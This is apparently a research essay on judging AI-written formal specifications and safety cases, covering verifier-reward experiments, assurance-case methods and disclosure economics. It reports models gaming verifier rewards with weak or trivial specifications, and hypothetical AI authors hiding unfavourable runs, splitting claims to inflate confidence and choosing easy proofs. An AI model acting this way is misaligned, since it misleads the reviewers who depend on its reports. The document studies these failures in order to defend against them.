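Each cell gives figures for the DLMF statements, Beyond Compilation (a graduate-level collection), and ProofNet (an undergraduate one). The combined checks let fewer errors through but flag far more statements that had been labeled "correct". However, about two thirds of the roughly 94 such statements flagged in Beyond Compilation had real defects, so their labels were wrong. The DLMF result may be slightly too favorable, because that collection includes past errors from the project in which Mei and Douglas developed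 the checks.

Newer models still struggle to find every difference between a formal statement and its source. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that studied Aletheia) tested eight models on 460 pairs of statements, along with the definitions needed to understand them. The models had to match each phrase with its formal counterpart and mark the mismatches. GPT-6 Astra was best at locating defects, but it found all of them in only 34.3% of the defective statements. It found them all in about 70% of statements with a single defect and 4.5% of those with two or more.

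Feng, Mao and colleagues also withheld the surrounding definitions for some pairs, which left 85 pairs without a definite answer. The best model recognised this in only 28.2% of the 85 and usually gave a confident verdict on the rest. Similarly, a judge can't tell exactly what "every final number matches the log" claims without knowing how the company uses the word "final".

### When the verifier's verdict is the reward

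These tests find weak specifications but don't show whether training produces them. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring that in *Re:Form*. They trained small language models to write specifications for Dafny programs that had none. They first fine-tuned the models on about 3,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward specifications that compiled and that the verifier accepted.

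To measure strength, Yan and colleagues compared each specification with a reference that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for the same program. A new specification counts as at least as strong if the verifier can prove that

$$\text{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow \text{Pre}_{\text{new}} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (\text{Post}_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow \text{Post}_{\text{ref}}).$$

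To pass the comparison with a reference specification, a machine-written specification must allow every input that the reference allows and guarantee at least as much about the output for those inputs. In another version of the training, the model earned an extra reward when its specification passed.

The table shows the results for models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters on 512 programs they hadn't seen. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

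| Model and training | Verifier accepts | At least as strong as the reference | Share of accepted specifications that are as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, fine-tuning only | 48.0% | 26.6% | 55% |
| 3 billion, verifier reward | 85.2% | 30.7% | 36% |
| 3 billion, verifier and strength rewards | 75.0% | 44.7% | 60% |
| 14 billion, fine-tuning only | 62.9% | 34.2% | 54% |
| 14 billion, verifier reward | 92.6% | 37.3% | 40% |
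| 14 billion, verifier and strength rewards | 85.9% | 55.3% | 64% |

After reinforcement learning with the verifier reward, a slightly larger share of all the specifications the model wrote were strong than before, at all five model sizes that Yan and colleagues tested. But among the specifications the verifier accepted, the strong share fell sharply. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the acceptance rate rose by 37.2 percentage points, and specifications that fell short of the reference accounted for 33.1 of those points.

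A reviewer of a safety case would see only the specifications that the verifier accepted. Slightly more than half of these were strong before training, compared with about one in three afterward. Acceptance therefore became a less reliable sign of a strong specification, even though the models produced a few more strong ones.

Yan and colleagues also report that strength kept declining during training under the verifier reward. It ended above its starting level, so it presumably rose early and then fell. They saw models leave out clauses that the verifier couldn't prove and add trivial ones, such as the statement that 11 is greater than 10.

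One example is a program that looks for a princess, marked "p", on a square grid. The reference specification requires the program to return a position on the grid that contains a "p". The model trained with only the verifier reward wrote that each coordinate is at least −1 and smaller than the width of the grid. This is true of the program, but it would also be true of a program that always returned the top left corner. The model trained with the strength reward required the position to contain a "p", unless the program returned (−1, −1), in which case there must be no "p" anywhere. That is better than the reference, which didn't cover grids without a princess.

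Leaving a clause out of a specification is sometimes reasonable. If the clause is false, the specification is better without it. If the model can't prove the clause, a weaker specification with a proof may still be more useful than a stronger one without. The omission is harmful when readers don't know what the model removed.

There are other reasons for caution. A specification can fail the comparison without being weaker, because it may be stronger in one respect and weaker in another, or because the verifier sometimes fails to prove things that are true. The models were also far smaller than the ones companies use now, and they wrote specifications directly, without reasoning in words first. Still, this study measured models that chose what to prove and earned rewards for proving it, which neither the Aletheia study nor the tests on impossible tasks did.

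Two other experiments trained models against faulty checks, although the models didn't write the specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the model had to write programs for specifications it was given. One specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned the same number could earn full reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every answer. In every repetition, the model trained with one overly lenient checker ended up with a lower true score than a model trained on the exact reward. A different lenient checker did more damage.

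### What a reward for strength changes

The strength reward in Re:Form worked well. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of strong specifications by 14 points and lowered acceptance by about ten points. But a model gets full marks as soon as its specification matches the reference, so the reward doesn't encourage it to improve on a poor reference.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which a program searches a list for an item with a certain name. The reference specification requires only that the item be there if the program answers "found", so a program that always answered "not found" would satisfy it. The reference rejects two out of eight wrong answers. A model trained with a reward like the one in Re:Form wrote a specification that rejects five. Because this already beat the reference, rejecting more would not have increased the model's reward. Huang and colleagues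 instead base the reward on the share of wrong answers that a specification rejects, and their model wrote one that rejects all eight.

Huang and colleagues' full reward totals up to 1 point: 0.05 for producing usable code, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if the verifier accepts it, and up to 0.50 for rejecting wrong outputs. A specification that requires nothing would still get 0.50, while a serious attempt that the verifier can't confirm gets 0.20. They therefore give zero to obviously empty specifications.

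They also removed parts of the reward to see what each one did, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 17.8% |
| Reward without the test on wrong outputs | 19.1% |
| Full reward | 22.2% |
| Reward without the verifier's verdict | 29.4% |

As in Re:Form, the verifier reward alone didn't make specifications weaker than they were at the start, but it strengthened them less than the full reward did. The bottom row is the worst result, although it looks best, because without the verifier's verdict in the reward, the model learned to write demanding specifications that its programs usually couldn't be shown to meet. The verifier accepted even fewer of them than after fine-tuning alone.

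Rewarding a model for stronger specifications doesn't eliminate weak ones either. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures from a 3-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning with this reward. Sixty were too weak, 51 failed verification, and four were trivial. A filter for trivial specifications would have caught those four but missed the 60 weak ones.

Both experiments measure a specification's strength against a program or a description of it, not against what people wanted the program to do. The strongest possible specification under Huang and colleagues' measure allows exactly the outputs the program produces, including any wrong ones. That is close to the kind of specification Moon and Varshney's barrier is supposed to prevent. Besides a reward for precision, a model trained this way would need a property supplied by someone who hasn't seen the code.

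## Judging whether a proved claim bears on safety

A specification can rule out a great deal and still tell a reviewer little about safety: the filter report that hid six of its eight runs passes C1's check on its numbers. To judge the relevance of a proof, meaning how far its result should change confidence in the top claim, a reviewer can take four steps:

1. Write down the side-claim that links the proof to the claim above it.
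2. Ask what would change if the author withdrew the proof.
3. Describe a system that satisfies the proof and is still unsafe, and judge how likely such a system is.
4. Compare how probable the evidence is if the top claim is true and if it is false.

Safety engineers have published methods that cover much of this, though mostly as proposals with small examples. The four steps assess one proof at a time. For whole arguments, Tim Kelly, who invented GSN, published a step-by-step review process in 2007, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018) includes it. A reviewer could apply the relevance test to each proof during such a review.

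### Writing the side-claim

According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), all notations for safety arguments build on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work from the 1950s. Toulmin used the term "warrant" for the reason for moving from evidence to a claim. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) point out that people often leave the warrant unstated.

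Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and assessing safety cases, makes the warrant harder to skip. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they ask for two claims about each piece of evidence: a claim about "something measured", which describes what the evidence is, and a claim about "something useful", which describes what it means for the system. The safety case's author then has to justify the step from the first claim to the second, with a side-claim if the step depends on conditions.

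For C1, the measured claim is that the report passed a checker, which has a machine-checked proof. If the useful claim is "this report does not mislead engineers", the side-claim has to be something like "a report whose numbers all match the log does not mislead". Once that is written down, anyone who remembers the filter report can see that it's false. The author can then narrow the useful claim to "this report won't mislead anyone through a miscopied number" and find other support for the rest.

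Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the gap with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that returned from missions, and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because the count covered only planes that had survived, it showed where a plane could take hits and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the parts with fewer holes, such as the engines, although the fuselage had seemed to need it more.

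With software, there may be several links between a proof and the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, separate four questions:

| Question | For the research assistant |
|---|---|
| Do the requirements make the system safe? | Would matching numbers, complete runs and fair wording be enough to keep engineers from being misled? |
| Does the specification capture the requirements? | Does the formula for C1 cover every number an engineer will see? |
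| Does the program meet the specification? | Does the checker reject every report that breaks the formula? |
| Is everything else in the program harmless? | Could some other part of the checker's code alter a report? |

The proof about the checker answers the third question. The computer scientist Cliff Jones, whom Bloomfield and Rushby quote, wrote that whether a specification does something useful "is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument".

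Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that the subclaims and the side-claim together guarantee the claim above. Few authors could manage that in a first draft. For unfinished steps, *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) suggests adding a side-claim that reads "something missing here", with no evidence under it, so that the gap stays visible until somebody deals with it.

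### Taking the proof away

If the author withdrew the proof that the checker works, the checker would still run, and it would still have caught every error that engineers planted in 1,000 old reports. The company would probably make the same decision about the assistant, in which case the proof added little to the argument, however much work it took to produce.

Switching off the checker would be a bigger change, because the assistant might start to miscopy numbers. A reviewer should judge the proof separately from the checker, because an author can easily defend a proof by pointing out how useful the checker is.

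If the author instead withdrew the comparison between the reports and the cluster's job records, nothing else in the safety case would deal with missing runs. A careful reviewer would probably refuse to approve the assistant until somebody replaced that comparison.

This step can give the wrong answer when two pieces of evidence address the same doubt. If two teams have independently audited the reports for missing runs, the author could withdraw either audit without changing much, even though both are relevant. So the reviewer should also ask what would happen if the author withdrew all the evidence that addresses that doubt.

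### Imagining an unsafe system that satisfies the proof

Almost any proof about a real system leaves some way for things to go wrong. For example, a memory fault could change a digit after the checker has passed a report, but this is so unlikely that it hardly affects the relevance of C1. Omitted runs, like those in the filter report, are much more likely. The reviewer therefore has to judge how likely the unsafe system is. She can look at past reports, what the assistant's training rewarded, and whether any other check would catch the problem.

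Breaking up claims that have several parts also helps, because evidence for the whole claim may not support each part. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a card drawn from a pack. Learning that the card is an ace raises the chance that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The chance that the card is red stays at 1 in 2, even though the ace of hearts is red, because half of the aces are black.

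The same thing can happen with the claim "this report is accurate and complete". C1 makes the whole claim more probable by supporting "accurate", even though it doesn't make "complete" any more probable. Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is to require support for every part of such a claim.

### Comparing the probabilities

Let $C$ be the claim that a report does not mislead, and $E$ the evidence that it passed some check. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem says how far the evidence should move the odds:

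$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\neg C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}.$$

All the numbers in this example are constructed. Suppose 20% of reports mislead. C1 passes 99% of the honest reports and 95% of the misleading ones, because most misleading reports contain no wrong number. An audit for omitted runs is less tidy. It passes 90% of the honest reports and 20% of the misleading ones. Out of 1,000 reports, 800 are honest and 200 mislead:

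| Check | Honest reports that pass | Misleading reports that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing report misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 792 | 190 | 1.04 | 19.3% |
| Audit for omitted runs | 720 | 40 | 4.5 | 5.3% |

Proving C1 lowers the chance that a report is misleading only from 20% to 19.3%. Passing the audit lowers it to 5.3%, even though the audit wrongly rejects 80 honest reports and lets 40 misleading ones through. The audit is therefore much more informative about whether a report is misleading, even though its result is uncertain and the proof is certain.

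More rigour in C1 wouldn't lower the 19.3% chance, because the calculation already treats C1's result as certain. Better auditing would reduce the chance to 2.7% if the auditors let through only 10% of the misleading reports.

C1 is still worth running because a failure is informative, although safety cases normally cite passes. C1 rejects 8 honest reports and 10 misleading ones, so a report that fails has a 56% chance of being misleading.

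In Assurance 2.0, assessors use *confirmation measures* to score how much a piece of evidence supports a claim. One of them is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is zero for irrelevant evidence. With base-10 logarithms, C1 scores 0.02 and the audit scores 0.65.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer such measures to the probability $P(C \mid E)$, which can be high only because the claim was already probable. The chance that the report is honest is 80.7% after C1 passes, but it was 80% before, so the pass adds little support.

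Reviewers can use the idea without any arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) consider a team that needs to show that its "test oracle", which decides whether a program passed a test, is sound. The team's evidence is that the oracle worked well on the previous version of the program. But the requirements have changed a little since then, and the old results would look the same whether or not the oracle handles the new requirements properly. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence has no value unless the team can say more about the oracle and the changes. In most cases, they recommend ratings such as low, medium and high instead of numbers. For C1, a reviewer could ask how surprised she would be to see a misleading report pass.

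### Attaching doubts to the argument

In Assurance 2.0, anyone who doubts part of an argument can attach a defeater to it. The argument is then not considered sound until the author deals with the defeater. An author who leaves it as a residual doubt has to show that the risk is negligible.

Suppose a reviewer attaches "a report can leave out unfavourable runs" to the side-claim for C1. The author could add a hundred more proofs about numbers, and the defeater would still be there. This makes defeaters a useful defence against an AI author that mostly supplies what is easy to prove, provided that somebody thinks of the right ones. (Language models can propose some.)

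*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. If nobody can remove or reduce a significant doubt, the case has failed to establish its top claim. The paper also notes that Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for how strong a confirmation measure has to be, so each team must choose one based on the risks.

An author could also dismiss a defeater too easily. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore recommends recording the reasons for each dismissal and the assumptions behind them, so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

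### Counting the doubts that remain

Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by counting doubts. Their approach, *eliminative argumentation*, goes back to Francis Bacon's idea that a hypothesis becomes more credible as people rule out reasons why it might be false. They distinguish three kinds of defeater:

| Kind | What it attacks | Example for the research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | An engineer has already misread a report and installed a useless safeguard |
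| Undermining | The evidence | The checker ran on a draft, not on the final report |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | A report can have correct numbers and leave out runs |

If the reviewer has found $n$ defeaters and the evidence eliminates $i$ of them, confidence is $i/n$. This records how many doubts are gone and isn't a probability, so 2/4 shouldn't be simplified to 1/2.

Goodenough and colleagues' main example is a program with four blocks of code. They want to know whether any block has an error that makes it fail every time it runs, so there are four rebutting defeaters, one for each block. A successful test that runs three of the blocks eliminates three defeaters and raises confidence from 0/4 to 3/4. A second test of the same three blocks would eliminate none. Goodenough and colleagues call such a test irrelevant because it can't increase confidence in any claim.

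Ordinary probability makes the test seem to add little. If each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an error, the program has a 99.6% chance of being free of them before the test and a 99.9% chance after it. Goodenough and colleagues think the count better explains why the test should make people more confident.

However, the count depends on how the author divides up the argument. The program has two possible paths, and the test follows one of them. Counting by path gives a confidence of 1/2 instead of 3/4, although the same block remains untested. Goodenough and colleagues warn against comparing such fractions between arguments. They also acknowledge that some defeaters are more likely or more important than others, which a simple count doesn't reflect.

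An AI author could inflate this score by splitting doubts, just as it could split C1 into six proved subclaims. Suppose a reviewer lists five ways a report could mislead, and C1 eliminates only "wrong numbers", for a score of 1/5. Splitting that doubt into six raises the score to 6/10, but the other four doubts, including missing runs, remain. So the reviewer should read the list of remaining doubts and give little weight to the fraction, and someone other than the author should draw up the list.

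### Objections to putting numbers on confidence

One objection to the likelihood ratio is that somebody has to make up the probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, agree that these are subjective judgements and say that assessors should preferably reach them by consensus.

But the conclusion may hold even if reviewers disagree a lot about the estimates. Suppose a second reviewer thinks that the audit passes 40% of misleading reports, twice the original figure, and that C1 passes only 80%. By her numbers, the chance that a passing report misleads is 10% after the audit and 16.8% after C1, so the audit is still the better evidence. C1 would have to reject more than half of misleading reports to match even this weaker audit. The company could replace some of the guesswork by writing misleading reports on purpose and counting how many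 pass, although those reports may not resemble the ones its assistant would produce.

*Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. An AI author that earns approval for high confidence would have a reason to overestimate it, so the reviewer should make her own estimates of confidence before she sees the author's.

Some methods try to calculate confidence in a whole argument from confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 of them. They took examples from the methods' own inventors, changed some details, and found that every method could produce implausible results.

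In one of these examples, the argument is that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated two hazards, and the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. The method gave almost no weight to the side-claim, which is the part of the argument that fails when a proof is irrelevant.

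Another example is averaging confidence across subclaims. If confidence is 95% in one subclaim and 50% in another, the average is 72.5%. Replacing the 95% subclaim with ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these faults arise because the methods calculate confidence in arguments that don't hold together logically. In Assurance 2.0, assessors check the logic and deal with the defeaters before they calculate anything, so they would reject an argument whose list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby's new formula also multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, so the hazard example gives 76.5% when that confidence is 85%, and 0.009% when it is 0.01%.

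This reply works well for the hazard example but less well for the averaging one, which Bloomfield and Rushby call contrived. They say that such arguments divide naturally into parts, and that if a team split one test campaign into ten, each small campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. That is true of tests, but a proof of one part of C1 is as certain as a proof of all of it. An AI author could therefore split a proved claim into ten without reducing confidence in any of the parts.

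Their formula protects against gains from splitting a claim by weighting each subclaim by its share of the risk, but this protection depends on who sets the weights. If wrong numbers account for 10% of the risk, the ten pieces have to share that 10%, so splitting gains nothing.

In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby calculated confidence in an argument by multiplying together the confidence in each of its parts. They pointed out that deleting a whole branch of evidence would raise the result. They no longer recommend this calculation for general use, and had already written that the absolute values mean little and that the purpose is to compare arguments and find weak spots. Other researchers are still proposing alternatives. For example, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives each claim separate values for belief, disbelief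 and uncertainty.

Past failures give reasons both for and against relying on numerical estimates. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too optimistic. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, and using a number might have exposed the misunderstanding.

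Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples concern calculations across a whole argument, so they don't count directly against a likelihood ratio for a single proof. A reviewer can reasonably use the ratio to decide which evidence to spend time on. Using a final figure of 97% to justify a whole safety case would be much harder to defend.

### A proof that is highly relevant

Some proofs provide much of the support for a safety argument. *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) gives an illustrative example in which the top claim is that nobody can start an engine without first proving who they are. The evidence is a proof that, in a model of the authentication protocol, an unauthenticated user can never reach the state called "start engine".

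The side-claim here is short and believable. If the model matches the real protocol, and the protocol is the only way to start the engine, then an unauthenticated user can't start it. Without the proof, the safety argument would have a serious gap, because testers could try only some of the sequences of actions an intruder might use. The system could satisfy the proof and still be unsafe only if the model were wrong or there were a way round the protocol, such as a loose pair of wires. Both are possible, but they are much narrower than "the report leaves something out".

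Suppose, for illustration, that the engine has a 20% chance of being insecure, and that the proof succeeds for 90% of secure designs and 5% of insecure ones. The likelihood ratio is then 18, and a successful proof lowers the chance that the engine is insecure from 20% to about 1.4%, whereas C1 barely changed it from the same starting point.

Goodenough and Weinstock list three doubts that an author has to remove before a proof counts: the proof may contain a bug, the model may not be credible, and the theorem may not express the property that people care about. A proof assistant can nearly eliminate the first doubt, but the other two need different evidence.

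Goodenough and Weinstock use a triangle to show the effect of an imperfect model. By Pythagoras' theorem, a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 has a long side of exactly 5. Suppose someone measures a real triangle and is 99% confident that each short side is within 0.02 of its stated length and that the angle is within one degree of a right angle. They calculate that she can be only 66% confident that the long side is within 0.02 of 5. The theorem is beyond doubt, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the angle, so she should measure that again.

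For the engine, they suggest several kinds of evidence that the model is credible. For example, a tool could have derived it from the actual code. Someone could also check that every state in the model is reachable, since the theorem would be vacuous if the "start engine" state were unreachable. The developers could also show that the proof failed on earlier versions of the model and succeeded only after they revised it.

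## Judging what the argument leaves out and how its evidence adds up

A safety case can consist entirely of relevant proofs and still ignore most of the ways a system could fail. Its pieces of evidence may also depend on one another, so several could be wrong for the same reason. A reviewer who assesses each proof separately will miss both problems.

### Why the number of proofs misleads

Suppose the company investigates every known case in which one of the research assistant's reports misled an engineer, and finds that wrong numbers caused 5% of the total harm, missing runs 45%, overstated wording 35%, and engineers' misreadings 15%. These percentages are the weights for C1, C2, C3 and C4.

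An AI author then submits a safety case with 42 leaves, the claims at the bottom of the diagram that evidence supports directly. Forty are claims about numbers under C1, and each has a proof. The other two have informal support, one under C2 from a comparison with the cluster's job records and one under C4 from a comprehension test. C3 has no leaves.

The argument has proofs for 40 of its 42 leaves (95%), but these account for only 5% of the risk, and another 400 proofs under C1 wouldn't change that share.

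A reviewer can calculate coverage, the share of the risk that the argument addresses, as

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_h w_h\,c_h,$$

where $w_h$ is the weight of hazard $h$ and $c_h$ is the share of that hazard that the evidence deals with. Suppose the proofs deal with all wrong numbers, the job records would reveal two thirds of missing runs, and the comprehension test covers half of the likely misreadings. Coverage is then

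$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.45 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.35 \times 0 + 0.15 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 42.5\%.$$

The comparison with the job records contributes 30 points, six times as much as all forty proofs. It is also less certain than a proof, so the reviewer should report the two kinds of support separately: 5% of the risk has proofs, 37.5% has informal evidence, and 57.5% has neither.

Readers looking at the diagram may not notice the missing 57.5%. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people evaluate diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong into branches, using the example of a car that fails to start. People were "quite insensitive to what had been left out", according to the abstract, and they thought a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches. Adding detail to the diagram had only small effects.

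If readers judge safety cases the same way, forty leaves beneath a single C1 box might not impress them much, but splitting C1 into several boxes at the top of the diagram would. The experiments were about cars, so they can't show how large either effect would be in safety cases.

### Listing the hazards before reading the argument

Since people overlook what a diagram omits, somebody should write down what it ought to contain before seeing it. The procedure has four steps:

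1. Someone other than the author lists the ways the system could cause harm and gives each a weight, without having seen the safety case.
2. The reviewer maps each leaf to the hazard it addresses and estimates how much of that hazard it deals with.
3. She lists every assumption, along with an owner, a named person who checks the assumption and warns the reviewers if it stops being true.
4. She reports the gaps, which include assumptions without owners.

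For the research assistant, the result might look like this:

| Hazard | Weight | Leaves | Main assumption | Owner | What the evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | 5% | 40 | The log is accurate | Head of the cluster team | Nothing |
| Missing runs | 45% | 1 | All runs use the cluster | Nobody | A third of missing runs |
| Overstated wording | 35% | 0 | None stated | – | Everything |
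| Misreadings | 15% | 1 | The people tested resemble busy engineers | Head of training | Half of likely misreadings |

The table shows where the author should work next. Having experts rate the wording would address up to 35% of the risk, and finding an owner for the assumption about the cluster would take an afternoon.

Some leaves may not fit any hazard on the list. A proof that the report's file name follows the company's format probably has no bearing on safety, but a leaf without a hazard can also mean that the list is missing one. The author often knows the system best, so it makes sense to let the author propose additions once the original list is on record. The reviewer can then see which hazards the author added and whether they are the ones with proofs.

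The weights are estimates, and people will disagree about them, but the disagreement may not matter much. Even if wrong numbers caused 25% of the harm, five times the original estimate, proofs would still cover far less than 95% of the risk.

### What the list itself can miss

The weights in the example add up to 100% without counting badly designed experiments, which can mislead an engineer even when the report is honest. If such experiments cause a fifth of all the harm, every other weight shrinks by a fifth, and coverage falls from 42.5% to 34%.

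The company missed this hazard because it started from known incidents. An engineer who reads an honest report of a weak test and installs a useless safeguard may never learn that it is useless, so the failure may never be recorded as an incident. A list based on past incidents also can't include failures that only a more capable assistant would produce.

The list should therefore include a row with a weight above zero for hazards nobody has thought of. No leaf can map to that row, so coverage can never reach 100%. That seems right, although any weight for the row is a guess.

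Two people can roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed by making separate lists and comparing them, a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one person lists 12 hazards, the other lists 10, and eight appear on both lists. The second person found two thirds of the first person's hazards, so her 10 are probably about two thirds of the total, which makes the total about 15. Together they have listed 14, so about one is missing.

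This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to think of. If two people learned from the same checklist, their lists will overlap more and miss the same hazards. That overlap alone will make the lists look nearly complete. The problem would probably be worse with two copies of one language model.

### What an omission reveals

Once a reviewer has a list of hazards, she has to interpret any gaps in the evidence about them. An author who provides no evidence about missing runs may have forgotten to look for them, or may have found some. Two economic models from 1981 give her reason to assume the worst, at least under certain conditions.

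Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling closed boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can say nothing or make a vague statement, but he can't lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

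Stanford lecturer Kevin Smith illustrates this reasoning in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with student grade averages spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 would rather reveal theirs. The remaining silent students then average 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 reveals theirs too, and this continues until silence implies a 2.0.

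Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, and the buyer can tell when he is concealing something. The buyer is extremely sceptical about anything missing, so the salesman reveals everything that matters.

The comparison with the job records nearly meets these conditions. The reviewer knows that the records exist, that comparing them with the reports takes little effort, and that the author had access to them. If the safety case omits the comparison, she should treat the omission as unfavorable evidence and ask for the comparison.

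This works even if the author doesn't intend to hide anything. The models assume a seller who wants a high price, but the reviewer only needs to know that good results are more likely than bad ones to end up in the safety case. Training on approval could produce that pattern, and so could a habit of leaving out unsuccessful runs.

### When the reviewer doesn't know what the author could have tested

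Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) cover the case where the audience can't be sure of that. The seller may have nothing to reveal, and if so, he can't prove it.

Suppose there is a chance $p$ that the seller hasn't counted his apples, and that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Applying the formula in Smith's slides, informed sellers stay silent whenever they have fewer than

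$$T = 100\,\frac{\sqrt{p}}{1+\sqrt{p}}$$

apples. If $p$ is 25%, then $T$ is about 33. Half of the unlabelled boxes come from sellers who don't know, and those contain 50 apples on average. The other half come from sellers who do know, and those average about 17. Buyers therefore value an unlabelled box at 33 apples, even if it contains two.

A little doubt is enough for this to happen. Even if only one seller in a hundred hasn't counted their apples, sellers with fewer than about nine can still pass as sellers who haven't counted.

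The same calculation works for an audit that would show whether runs are missing. Let $b$ be the chance, before the reviewer reads the safety case, that runs are missing, and let $q$ be the chance that the author carried out the audit. If the audit is always right and the author includes only clean results, then

$$P(\text{runs are missing} \mid \text{no audit in the safety case}) = \frac{b}{1-q(1-b)}.$$

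With $b$ at 30%, the reviewer learns the following from an omission:

| Chance that the author did the audit | Chance that runs are missing, if the safety case contains no audit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 10% | 32% |

In the bottom row, the omission barely changes her estimate of 30%. An AI author may be able to run hundreds of tests that the reviewer couldn't name, and most of them would fall near the bottom of the table. She won't notice that a test is missing if she has never thought of it.

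The inference is also weaker when disclosure takes money or time. In a version of the model that Smith credits to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, the seller has to pay to disclose. If a label costs as much as ten apples, sellers with fewer than 20 apples won't label their boxes, and an unlabelled box contains ten apples on average. Similarly, if a safety argument leaves out an audit that would have taken three months, that is weaker evidence than if it leaves out a comparison that would have taken three minutes.

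Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data, and shows that in one equilibrium the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The report on the harmful-answer filter did this when it gave the best two of eight runs.

A buyer who knows how much data the salesman has can allow for selective reporting. Suppose a reviewer has time for five test results, and each test gives a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. If the author ran only five tests, the average score she sees will be about 50. If the author ran 20 and showed her the best five, the average will be about 86, and if the author ran 100, about 97, though the system is equally mediocre in all three cases. If she doesn't know how many tests were run, she can't tell whether a high average comes from a good system or from picking the best of many results. Milgrom suggests modelling the case where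 nobody can verify how much data the salesman has, but doesn't pursue it.

Real people are less sceptical than the buyers in these models. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one person chose whether to share information with another. Senders shared good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. A safety reviewer may wait years for feedback or never get any.

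The company can restore some of the inference by automatically recording every test the author runs, in a log the author can't edit. The reviewer would then know how many results she isn't seeing. The log would also protect honest authors who never ran a test, by showing that they hadn't run it. Without it, the reviewer suspects every author who doesn't report a result. In the apple example, a seller who hasn't counted gets the price of 33 apples for a box that holds 50 on average.

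Withheld results sometimes surface later. According to the abstract of Jung and Kwon's paper, if bad news emerges from another source and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than investors feared, investors can tell that the managers had been holding something back. Likewise, if a reviewer discovers missing runs and the author immediately produces an old audit that found only a few missing, she should ask what else the author has.

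### Evidence that fails together

Even a safety case that covers every hazard can give too much confidence if its evidence is correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that a new AI agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Together, the papers make scheming look very unlikely if they are independent. But they may all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

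Constructed figures show how much this can matter. If each of ten studies has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, all ten fail together with probability

$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001,$$

or once in ten billion cases. If they fail only when a shared assumption is wrong, and it has a 10% chance of being wrong, they all fail together in 10% of cases. That is a billion times as often, although each study is exactly as reliable as before.

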